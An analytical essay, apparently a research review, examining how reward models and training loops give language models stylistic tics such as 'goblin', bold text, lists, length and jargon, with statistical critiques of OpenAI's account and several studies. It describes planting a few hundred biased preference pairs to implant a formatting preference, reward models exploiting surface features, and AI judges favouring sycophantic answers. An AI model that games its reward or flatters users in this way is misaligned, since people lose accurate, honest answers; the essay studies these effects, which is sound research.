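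The comparison has to stay within a task because tasks can differ in both their scores and how often a word appears. Suppose a reward gives every fantasy story a score of 0.8 and every answer about tax a score of 0.4, whatever words they contain. The word "goblin" appears in 60 of 100 stories and in 2 of 100 tax answers. If we pool all 200 texts, those with "goblin" have an average score of 0.79 and those without it have 0.52, so the word seems to raise the score even though the difference within each task is zero.

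Comparing within a task also fits the way training works, since the covariance that moves a word's frequency is between answers to one prompt.

Answers to the same task can still differ in many ways. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted the reward to encourage playfulness. OpenAI describes the cause in two slightly different ways. Near the start, it writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which implies that the goblins themselves were rewarded. Later, it writes that playful style was rewarded and that some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the tic, which would make playfulness a confounder.

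OpenAI could have tested these explanations without training anything, but it doesn't report doing so. It could have replaced "goblin" in existing answers with a duller word, such as "nuisance", and scored them again with the same reward. Lower scores would mean that the reward favored the word itself, while unchanged scores would mean that it favored something else in those answers.

The 76.2 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that fits is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16 of them. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would have higher scores for creatures about one time in 75. If OpenAI had chosen a single reward to test in advance, this would be fairly strong evidence against that reward. But if OpenAI had searched through 20 unrelated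 rewards for one that stood out, there would be nearly a one in four chance of at least one doing this well by luck.

The result is less likely to be luck because OpenAI already suspected personality training before it ran the comparison, and the audit may have covered far more than 21 datasets. But the percentage is only the share of datasets in which the difference was positive. A reward that slightly favoured goblins in most datasets would give the same percentage as one that strongly favoured them.

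### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so the reward could not directly explain goblins in other answers. To check whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it.

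Transfer is possible because the model uses the same parameters under every prompt. If training raises the logit of "goblin" by the same amount everywhere, the probability of such a rare word grows by about the same factor everywhere. For example, its frequency might rise from 10 to 40 per million tokens with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.4 without it. Both rates quadruple, consistent with the "nearly equal" proportional rise in OpenAI's data, but the absolute increase is 100 times as large with the prompt. Ordinary users could therefore have seen very few additional goblins.

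Tracking the model during training has a clear advantage over counting words in ChatGPT's traffic, because the results do not depend on which users choose Nerdy. But it does not show that the Nerdy reward caused the rise both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Another reward that favoured a chatty, whimsical style in both cases would also make the two curves rise together. To test this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model from the same starting point without the Nerdy reward and check whether goblins still became more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports no such run, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

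A rewarded word does not always spread to other prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately taught small models to say "goblin" under a similar nerdy prompt, and the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt.

The chart of personalities does not show mentions growing by nearly the same proportion everywhere. They rose by 3,881 per cent in Nerdy but by 64 per cent in Default. The chart compares released models in everyday use, while OpenAI's tracking followed a model in training. Later training may have removed some goblin mentions from ordinary answers, or the chart may include changes unrelated to this reward. OpenAI does not discuss the discrepancy. Much less of the habit seems to have reached ordinary users of GPT-5.4 than the parallel rise in training would suggest.

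### How a model's answers become training data

A reward changes the model it trains and can also affect later models, because developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT examples. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a playful style earns a reward and some of the playful answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and its answers go into the SFT data, which makes goblins more likely still.

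Copying alone would not produce that last step, because a model that learns to imitate a fair sample of its own answers should, on average, use "goblin" about as often as before. For the habit to grow, the way developers choose examples has to favour answers that contain the word. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers contain it, and these are twice as likely as the others to end up in the SFT data, perhaps because they scored well. About 2 per cent of the examples then contain the word. If the next model learns to match that rate and its answers are selected in the same way, about 4 per cent of the next set of examples will contain it.

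Reusing a model's answers as training data can also carry a word into new settings. If developers add answers written under the Nerdy prompt to the SFT data without that prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not say whether it did this.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", but it does not say how many it found or how many examples the data contained. A small share might be enough to influence the model, as it may have been for "serendipity" in OLMo. But finding these words in the data doesn't show that earlier models put them there, or that they were out of place, since a guide to a fantasy game, for example, should mention goblins.

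The search also turned up other creatures. OpenAI classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Telling the two apart requires reading the sentences, because a list of words that have become more common counts a frog in a biology answer the same way as a raccoon in a metaphor about messy code. Cleaning the data also requires reading the sentences, because a filter that discards every example containing "pigeon" will also discard sensible answers about birds.

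The loop also complicates the stage-by-stage comparison that would be possible with OLMo. A word that is already common after SFT could still come from a reward used on an earlier model, if that model's answers ended up in the SFT data. A researcher who examined only GPT-5.5 might correctly find "goblin" in its SFT examples but not learn how the word got there.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in the answers of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. This shows that the Nerdy prompt had been eliciting them. It is little evidence about the reward, because removing a personality option does not retrain the model. If everyone who had used Nerdy switched to other personalities and got goblins at the rate usual there, mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model.

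For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

So the prompt cannot be the full explanation. We would expect the rise in GPT-5.5 if the model had learned to say "goblin" from its SFT data, but also if OpenAI had still used the Nerdy reward in training, because a model can be trained for a personality that never appears in the product. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

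A change in how people used the model may have added to the rise. *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that people first noticed the habit when they used GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents. One of them wrote that the model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Programmers and engineers were blaming gremlins for unexplained faults long before chatbots, so if a model is used more for debugging, it has more occasions to mention gremlins.

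OpenAI staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction the company added as a stopgap, which told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction hides the habit without changing the model's parameters, so goblin counts in Codex reflect both the instruction and the training. OpenAI also published a command that removes the goblin lines, so outsiders could run the same coding tasks with and without them.

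The first model trained after both fixes should be more informative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), new GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, and they could be the first such models if their training began late enough. Fewer mentions of goblins would suggest that the fixes worked, but would not confirm that the Nerdy reward was the original cause, because removing creature words from the training data should make them rarer whatever caused them.

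### What outsiders found

Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted a statement by Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. Arena had plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and confirmed the trend. Arena gave the models no instruction against mentioning creatures, so its GPT-5.5 data avoid the problem with Codex. The data independently support the claim that the outputs changed, but they provide no evidence about the reward, which only OpenAI can examine.

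The forum post also describes a small experiment in which five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, were each asked ten times for a creature beginning with G. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times and the others never did; GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 not once. When asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each produced one goblin in ten answers, and the later models produced none.

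The author took this as evidence against the idea that human feedback had produced the goblins, and leaned towards the view that they appeared when the model was acting as a coding assistant. A day later, that conclusion looked premature. A model that mentioned goblins in one conversation out of five would still produce none in ten about one time in nine, so ten answers are too few to detect an occasional habit. More importantly, naming a creature on request is a different task from using one as a metaphor for a software bug. GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins most in the word games, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were the models that often mentioned them in conversations with people. Parikh's "pick a word" test may be limited as a guide to ordinary prose for the same reason.

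Scott Alexander, a blogger quoted in the post, had come closer. He guessed that models trying too hard to write well become fixated on a few tricks, and that one or two human raters had been fond of goblins. After OpenAI published its explanation, a commenter on the post said he had been right. Feedback in training had strengthened the habit, as he guessed, but OpenAI doesn't mention any raters who liked goblins. It also doesn't explain how the Nerdy reward came to favour creatures, or whether its scores came from people, another model or written criteria.

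Other verbal habits of OpenAI's later models may have a different origin. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol write research papers, and found "rather than" in every one of them, at a higher rate than in human papers from 2019 or 2026. Anthropic's Claude models also used the phrase in nearly every paper, though less heavily. In a comparison of training stages, the rate was no higher in the finished model than after SFT, so preference training and reinforcement learning do not seem to have added to it there. An investigation of "rather than" would therefore do better to start with the SFT examples than with the reward signals, where "goblin" was traced.

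## Bold text, lists and length: changing one feature at a time

Researchers have tested bold text, lists, jargon and length by changing one feature of a response, keeping the rest as close to the original as they can, and checking whether the judge's choice changes. OpenAI could have tested "goblin" the same way.

### Removing the bold and keeping the words

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with counts. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the percentage of preferred responses that contain the feature, and the second is the percentage of dispreferred ones:

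| Data set | Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | people | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.08 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.58 / 1.32 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 3.17 / 2.32 |

AlpacaEval has by far the largest gap for bold, but one answer in every AlpacaEval pair comes from GPT-4, so the gap partly reflects who wrote the answers. Emojis are 18 per cent more common in the responses people preferred, but only 8 per cent more common in those GPT-4 preferred in UltraFeedback. These counts hardly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 prefers responses with emojis and links and that people don't.

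Their editing test is more informative. They took answers from several chat models, removed one feature at a time, and had a range of judges compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold 89.5 per cent of the time, the one with emojis 86.75 per cent and the one with a list 75.75 per cent. In one example, GPT-4 ranked a solution to a trigonometry problem below a more rigorous one, but reversed the ranking when some phrases in the less rigorous solution were in bold.

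ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the Gemma and Mistral answers in Huang and Goyal's study, chose the version with bold text 98 per cent of the time but the version with lists only 50.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Gemma-2-9B-IT used bold in 87 per cent of its AlpacaEval answers, so bold text may explain some of ArmoRM's preference for Gemma.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on a collection of 700,000 preference pairs that they had counted too. This makes it possible to compare the data gap with the effect of each feature on its own:

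| Feature | Preferred (%) | Dispreferred (%) | Ratio | FsfairX chose the version with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40 | 1.74 | 1.38 | 95.5 |
| List | 14.99 | 10.77 | 1.39 | 68.5 |
| Link | 2.15 | 1.89 | 1.14 | 64.5 |
| Affirmative phrase such as "Sure" | 5.58 | 5.19 | 1.08 | 59.5 |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41 | 15.93 | 0.97 | 28.5 |
| Emoji | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 15.0 |

FsfairX favoured the four features that were more common in the preferred responses and disfavoured the two that were less common. If each match were a coin toss, all six would match one time in 64. The ratios also put the features in almost the same order as FsfairX's choices, but they do not predict how strong each preference is. Bold and lists have nearly the same ratio, but FsfairX chose bold almost every time and lists about two times in three.

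The results for Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, match its training data much less closely. Zhang and colleagues used the change in its log-probabilities as a reward. This reward favoured the version with bold only 37.5 per cent of the time and the one with emojis 26.5 per cent, although both features were slightly more common in the preferred responses. It favoured the version with exclamation marks 72 per cent of the time, although these were less common in the preferred responses (22.50 per cent) than in the rejected ones (23.96 per cent). The result for exclamation marks is the opposite of what the counts predict, although Zhang and colleagues call Zephyr's results consistent with its training data.

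The way they scored Zephyr may be partly responsible. The score is a sum over tokens, and DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. If most terms in the sum are negative, deleting almost any token raises the score. This could explain the results for bold and emojis, but not the preference for exclamation marks.

### Planting a few hundred biased pairs

An editing test shows what a reward model favours, but not where the preference came from. To find out whether training data can create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues planted one. They removed the responses with bold or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had the feature. They trained a reward model on each mixture and repeated the editing test:

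| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold (%) | Chose list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is about 500 pairs at most. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two responses in each planted pair differ only in the feature. The reward model can fit those pairs only by giving the feature a higher score. In an ordinary pair, any of many differences could explain the preference.

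Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5 per cent in the first row as a sign that filtering does not remove the bias towards bold. With 200 pairs, that figure is only about two standard errors above 50 per cent. If the preference is real, it may come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they turned into a reward model and which used bold in 54 per cent of its AlpacaEval answers.

They then used the reward models to train a language model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst answers became a DPO pair. When the reward model had a planted preference for bold text or lists, the trained model used them more often. The runs differed only in the reward model, so the planted pairs caused the difference, unless it was due to chance variation between runs. The studies of emojis, "nuanced" and "goblin" lack this kind of causal evidence,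 but here the researchers had planted the preference themselves.

The effect on the answers was moderate. In Zhang and colleagues' chart, no trained model used bold in more than 65 per cent of its AlpacaEval answers or lists in more than 70 per cent. In a separate count, the original Llama used bold in 54 per cent and lists in 67.5 per cent. A model that already formats most of its answers has little room to do so more often.

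The effect was stronger when training continued on fresh answers. Zhang and colleagues compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each, in which the latest model wrote new answers and the reward model ranked them. After the first round, the model used bold and lists about as often as the one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, but after the later rounds it used them considerably more. Each round creates new preference pairs with their own data gap, so the final shift in output can't be predicted by counting features in the original data.

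Deleting every pair with formatted responses left a reward model with almost no preference for or against bold text and lists, which it favoured in 49 and 52.5 per cent of comparisons respectively. But the deletion removed 57 per cent of the data, and the model's accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4 to 64.4 per cent. Training on a random 43 per cent of the pairs would have shown how much of this drop came from having less data.

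Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives two scores, one for quality and one for format. During training, they penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. Using only the quality score, they got 50.5 per cent for bold, 53 per cent for lists, and 72.8 per cent on the difficult comparisons. However, the penalty applies even where format and quality are really linked, so if careful writers use more lists, the quality score will give them less credit for their care.

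### Are people biased too?

If readers find a list easier to follow, a good reward model should prefer it too, but Zhang and colleagues treat any departure from an even split as bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares reward models' preferences with people's on the same edited pairs, using 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

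To make each pair, they had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add a feature such as jargon, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because any rewriting by GPT-4o may also smooth the prose or change the tone. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those changes with the effect of jargon. When both versions are rewrites, such side effects should largely cancel.

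Four open reward models chose the more structured response 89.5 per cent of the time on average, and people did so about equally often. In this case a strong preference for a surface feature matched what readers wanted. Length and jargon were different:

| Feature added | Reward models chose it (%) | People chose it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 |

The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, but still more often than people did. On individual pairs, they disagreed with the majority of people more than 50 per cent of the time. The figures in the table imply a disagreement rate of about 49 per cent if the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, so on jargon these reward models matched people's preferences no better than chance. Three AI models used as judges chose the sycophantic response about 75 to 85 per cent of the time,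 while people were evenly split.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. People rejected jargon four times out of five when little else changed, although the counts alone would suggest that judges mildly preferred it.

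Subject knowledge could be a confounder behind this result. Writers who know the subject may use more technical terms, and judges may have rewarded their knowledge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating the jargon also made it more noticeable. The amount of jargon also matters. Their sample rewrite about exercise uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis", far more jargon than in most answers with some technical vocabulary.

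Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data. The figures fit that view, but none of these reward models was trained on data without the patterns, so their preferences could also come from other sources, such as the language models they started from.

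The edits also change more than the method intends. The sample edit for length adds technical terms and a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, so it changes jargon and content too. It is hard to see how GPT-4o could lengthen an answer and "change nothing else", as it was instructed to do. The human judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves, who knew what the study was about.

### Training against a feature

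Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to change the reward models' preferences. They selected training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the dispreferred one, producing 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. After further training on these pairs, the reward models chose the response with jargon 25.8 percentage points less often (95 per cent confidence interval 12.5 to 39.1). The drop was 29.8 points for vagueness and 15.2 for length, but the interval for length runs from 0.7 to 29.7.

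This shows that a data gap can move a reward model's preference, at least when researchers create the gap on purpose. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17.0 points for jargon and 22.7 for vagueness. It fell by 3.4 points for length, well within the range of chance. It rose by 4.7 points for structure, also within the range of chance. A rise there makes sense, though, because the reward models' preferences on structure already agreed with people's, and the training weakened their preference for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a language model's answers is unknown.

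### Longer responses contain more of almost everything

Length is the best-known confounder in preference data. In every data set Zhang and colleagues counted, the preferred responses were longer on average, by 13 to 36 per cent. A longer response is more likely to contain a list, an emoji or any given word, so a judge who merely likes long answers will produce a data gap for nearly every token.

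A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the LMSYS-Arena data, preferred responses average 191.64 words and dispreferred ones 159.77, a ratio of 1.2. Suppose that all responses on each side have the average length, and that a feature is equally likely to appear at any point in the text. If a share $p$ of the dispreferred responses contains it, length alone would raise this to $1-(1-p)^{1.2}$ in the preferred ones:

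| Feature | Dispreferred (%) | Expected from length alone (%) | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.54 | 5.42 | 7.61 |
| List | 31.67 | 36.67 | 38.84 |
| Exclamation mark | 15.77 | 18.60 | 18.52 |
| Emoji | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Link | 1.08 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

Length could account for the whole gap in exclamation marks, emojis and links, and for most of the gap in lists, but for less than half of the gap in bold text. The assumptions are crude, but the calculation takes a minute and would be a sensible first check on any data gap.

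Matching is more reliable. A researcher can keep only pairs whose responses differ in length by, say, less than 5 per cent, and check whether the gap remains. Length should exclude formatting marks, because otherwise bold text will make a response count as longer. But matching can remove too much. If lists tend to make answers longer, a list of the same length as a plain paragraph is an unusually short list. The comparison then shows whether judges like lists at a given length, but leaves out any advantage lists gain by encouraging fuller answers.

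### Regression on several features

Regression uses all the pairs and can adjust for several features at once. The comparison site Arena adds style to the Bradley–Terry model that it uses to rank chatbots. In its basic form, the probability that a voter prefers the answer of model A to that of model B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\big[f_k(y_A) - f_k(y_B)\big]\Big)$$

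Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $f_k(y)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in answer $y$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. The four features in the first version were the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and emotional tone.

The strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ account for whatever is consistently better or worse about each model, so the weight for bold depends on how votes vary when the same two models use more or less bold. This helps with pairs written by two different models, unless one of them always wins, as Gemma did against Mistral.

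When LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, introduced the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. This suggests that some voters chose the smaller models for their style, or for something else that correlates with length and formatting.

Regression works poorly when features nearly always occur together. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of each weight is $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, a researcher needs about five times as many pairs for the same precision, and at 0.99 about 50 times as many. If every response with bold labels also has a list, and the amounts always rise and fall together, the data determine only the combined effect, however many pairs there are. Any split of that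 effect between bold and lists fits equally well. Some software will still report a separate weight for each feature, often by dividing the credit evenly.

Editing can separate these features because it creates the missing combinations, such as a list without bold. But a judge's reaction to an odd-looking combination may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary responses.

### A small gap and answers twice as long

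In some preference data, preferred and dispreferred responses hardly differ in their surface features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 169,000 pairs. They report that preferred responses averaged 956 characters and dispreferred ones 940. The correlation between being preferred and containing polite phrases was about −0.007.

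These averages probably understate the relative difference, because the samples that Oprea and Bâra print contain the whole conversation, most of which is identical on both sides. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives much shorter averages for the same data set, 79.6 tokens against 75.7. At roughly four characters per token, the gap of 3.9 tokens is about 16 characters, the same as in Oprea and Bâra's figures, but it is 5 per cent of the length rather than 2. Polite phrases in the shared part of the conversation would weaken the correlation for politeness in the same way.

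When Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on these pairs with DPO, its answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, even though the length gap within the pairs was only 5 per cent. A researcher who judged from that gap that length was harmless would have been badly wrong. The DPO formula itself may contribute. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified version shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent.

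Park and colleagues correct for length differently, by adding $\alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)$ to the difference inside DPO's logistic function. Here $\alpha$ acts like a regression coefficient for length, except that the researcher sets it in advance. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the other, the formula gives that response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred before training starts. Because length already accounts for part of the preference, the pair's weight in the first update is 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Models trained this way wrote answers only slightly longer than before DPO.

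The small length gap in HH-RLHF shows that length explains few of the individual choices. A judge who always picked the longer response would often disagree with the labels. But length could still have mattered to some judges or on some prompts, because opposite preferences can cancel in the average. HH-RLHF contains both ordinary requests and attempts to get harmful advice. If judges preferred answers 20 tokens longer for ordinary requests and 20 tokens shorter for harmful ones, and the two were equally common, the average gap would be zero, yet DPO could still teach the model both habits.

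Oprea and Bâra's results hint at something similar. Refusals were about equally common in preferred and dispreferred responses, appearing in 72 to 73 per cent of each. But giving a reward model a separate refusal signal raised its score for distinguishing preferred from dispreferred responses from 0.74 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding length raised it to 0.77. Oprea and Bâra attribute such gains to interactions between features, though they give no margin of error for these small differences. A researcher could check for preferences that cancel out by counting a feature separately for each kind of prompt before concluding that it has no data gap.

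## Comparing token probabilities in context instead of counts

Counting a feature separately for each kind of prompt works only if the researcher has thought of the right kinds. Researchers can make a finer comparison, without grouping prompts, by running both versions of a model over the same text and comparing the probabilities they give to the next token at each position.

### A word whose total does not change

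Suppose a firm trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and to stop apologising to everyone else. It then looks at the probability that an answer starts with "Sorry":

| Prompts | Probability before | Probability after | Expected count before | Expected count after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 0.30 | 0.80 | 30 | 80 |
| 1,000 ordinary questions | 0.06 | 0.01 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | | | 90 | 90 |

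A word count finds 90 before and 90 after, although training changed the word's probability on every prompt.

The simplest measure of the change at one position is the log-ratio of the two probabilities for the token that stands there:

$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For "Sorry" this is +0.98 on the harmful requests and −1.79 on the ordinary questions. It ignores every other token that could have stood there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole vocabulary:

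$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If we treat all other openings as a single alternative, the KL divergence is 0.53 for the harmful requests and 0.03 for the ordinary questions. KL divergence is never negative, so opposite changes can't cancel when we average it, but it doesn't show which tokens became more probable. Ranks are cruder but easier to read. We sort the vocabulary by the old model's probabilities and find the rank of the new model's most probable token.

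Because both models are given the same preceding words, comparing their probabilities can separate a change at one token from its effects on later tokens. If bold labels became more common only because more answers now open with "1.", the probability of "1." will change but the probability of a label, given the text before it, will not. The comparison also needs fewer answers than counting, because the probabilities come directly from the models instead of being estimated from samples. It requires access to those probabilities and, in its simplest form, two models with the same tokenizer.

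### Few positions change, and many of them are matters of style

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used ranks to measure what assistant training changes. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts, choosing its most probable token each time, and checked how highly the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. The token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. They call a position shifted if the token ranked below the top three. They report that 5 to 7 per cent of positions were shifted across three pairs of base models and assistants, but the Llama averages imply 7.8 per cent.

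The tokens that shifted most often were words such as "However", "Here", "cannot", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size. Much the same words shifted in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, two of the three assistants, which had gone through SFT but no preference training. So a model can pick up these habits without preference training, which is another reason to doubt that human feedback must be the cause of "delve".

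*Nudging* (2024) repeats the comparison with larger models and finds that the base model and the assistant disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. This may be part of the reason why style words stand out. A sentence can start in many acceptable ways, so a small shift in probability can change which word ranks first, while it would take a very large shift to displace "Chihuahua".

Comparing ranks also misses some changes in probability. A token that goes from 40 to 95 per cent can rank first both times, and a rare word like "nuanced" could become far more probable without ever ranking first. The 92.2 per cent was measured with the base model reading the assistant's text, so it doesn't show that the two models would write nearly the same answers. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model continues in the same manner, and Lin and colleagues found that the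 divergence shrinks as the answer goes on. If it had written the whole answer itself, the base model might have begun with another question and never mentioned the Chihuahua.

### Swapping tokens between two models

If training changes only a few positions, we can test whether those positions account for the change in behaviour. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical* for reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained using the SimpleRL and DAPO recipes. They measured the difference between two models' distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 to log 2 (about 0.69).

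On text written by the trained models, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO, whose settings allow larger updates. The average divergence was highest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again at the end. Even where the trained and base models differed clearly, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes.

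Then they swapped tokens. The base model writes the solution, but wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold, the next token comes from the trained model. After a fixed number of such interventions, the base model finishes alone. The reverse experiment inserts the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. These are the results for AIME 2024, an American maths competition, not counting swaps that happened to insert the same token:

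| Trained version | Tokens inserted from | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps (%) | Accuracy with swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | trained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| DAPO | trained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens per answer from SimpleRL were enough to raise the base model's score from 5.3 to over 14 per cent, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7 per cent.

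Meng and colleagues changed the token choices themselves, so their results are causal evidence about the outputs. A small number of choices produces nearly all of the gain in accuracy, partly because each one alters everything that follows. The results don't show where in the training data those choices came from. They also give a reason not to judge tokens by how reasonable they seem, since most of the base model's substitutes seemed reasonable and still made the solutions go wrong.

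The same design would also work for questions of style. A researcher could take the first few tokens of each answer from the assistant, let the base model write the rest, and count the asterisks that mark bold text. If the base model used bold as often as the assistant usually does, the habit would depend mostly on how answers begin.

### The same token in opposite directions

Averaging the changes for each token across positions gives a simple list of words, but it can hide where the changes occurred. Meng and colleagues found "the" among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions because the word is so common, but at the great majority of its occurrences the two distributions barely differed.

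Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* that token probabilities can also change in either direction. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model is trained on text it writes itself, with a teacher model scoring every token. Their teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For each token the student wrote, they computed $\Delta_t$ from the teacher's probabilities before and after that reinforcement learning. They then excluded from the student's training the 5 per cent of positions with the lowest $\Delta_t$ in each run.

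In one batch, the excluded positions contained 547 different tokens, and 366 of them (about two-thirds) also appeared in an equally large set of positions with the highest values. The teacher's training had sharply lowered the probability of these 366 tokens in some places and raised it in others, so we can't assign any of them a single direction of change.

Token identity still carries some information. Common tokens will appear in both groups because they occur so often, but some tokens fall disproportionately in one. "Check" was excluded in 99 of its 425 occurrences (23 per cent), against an average of 5 per cent for all tokens. "Need" was excluded in 104 of 2,967 (3.5 per cent). Ranking by count would put "need" ahead of "check", even though "need" was excluded at a below-average rate.

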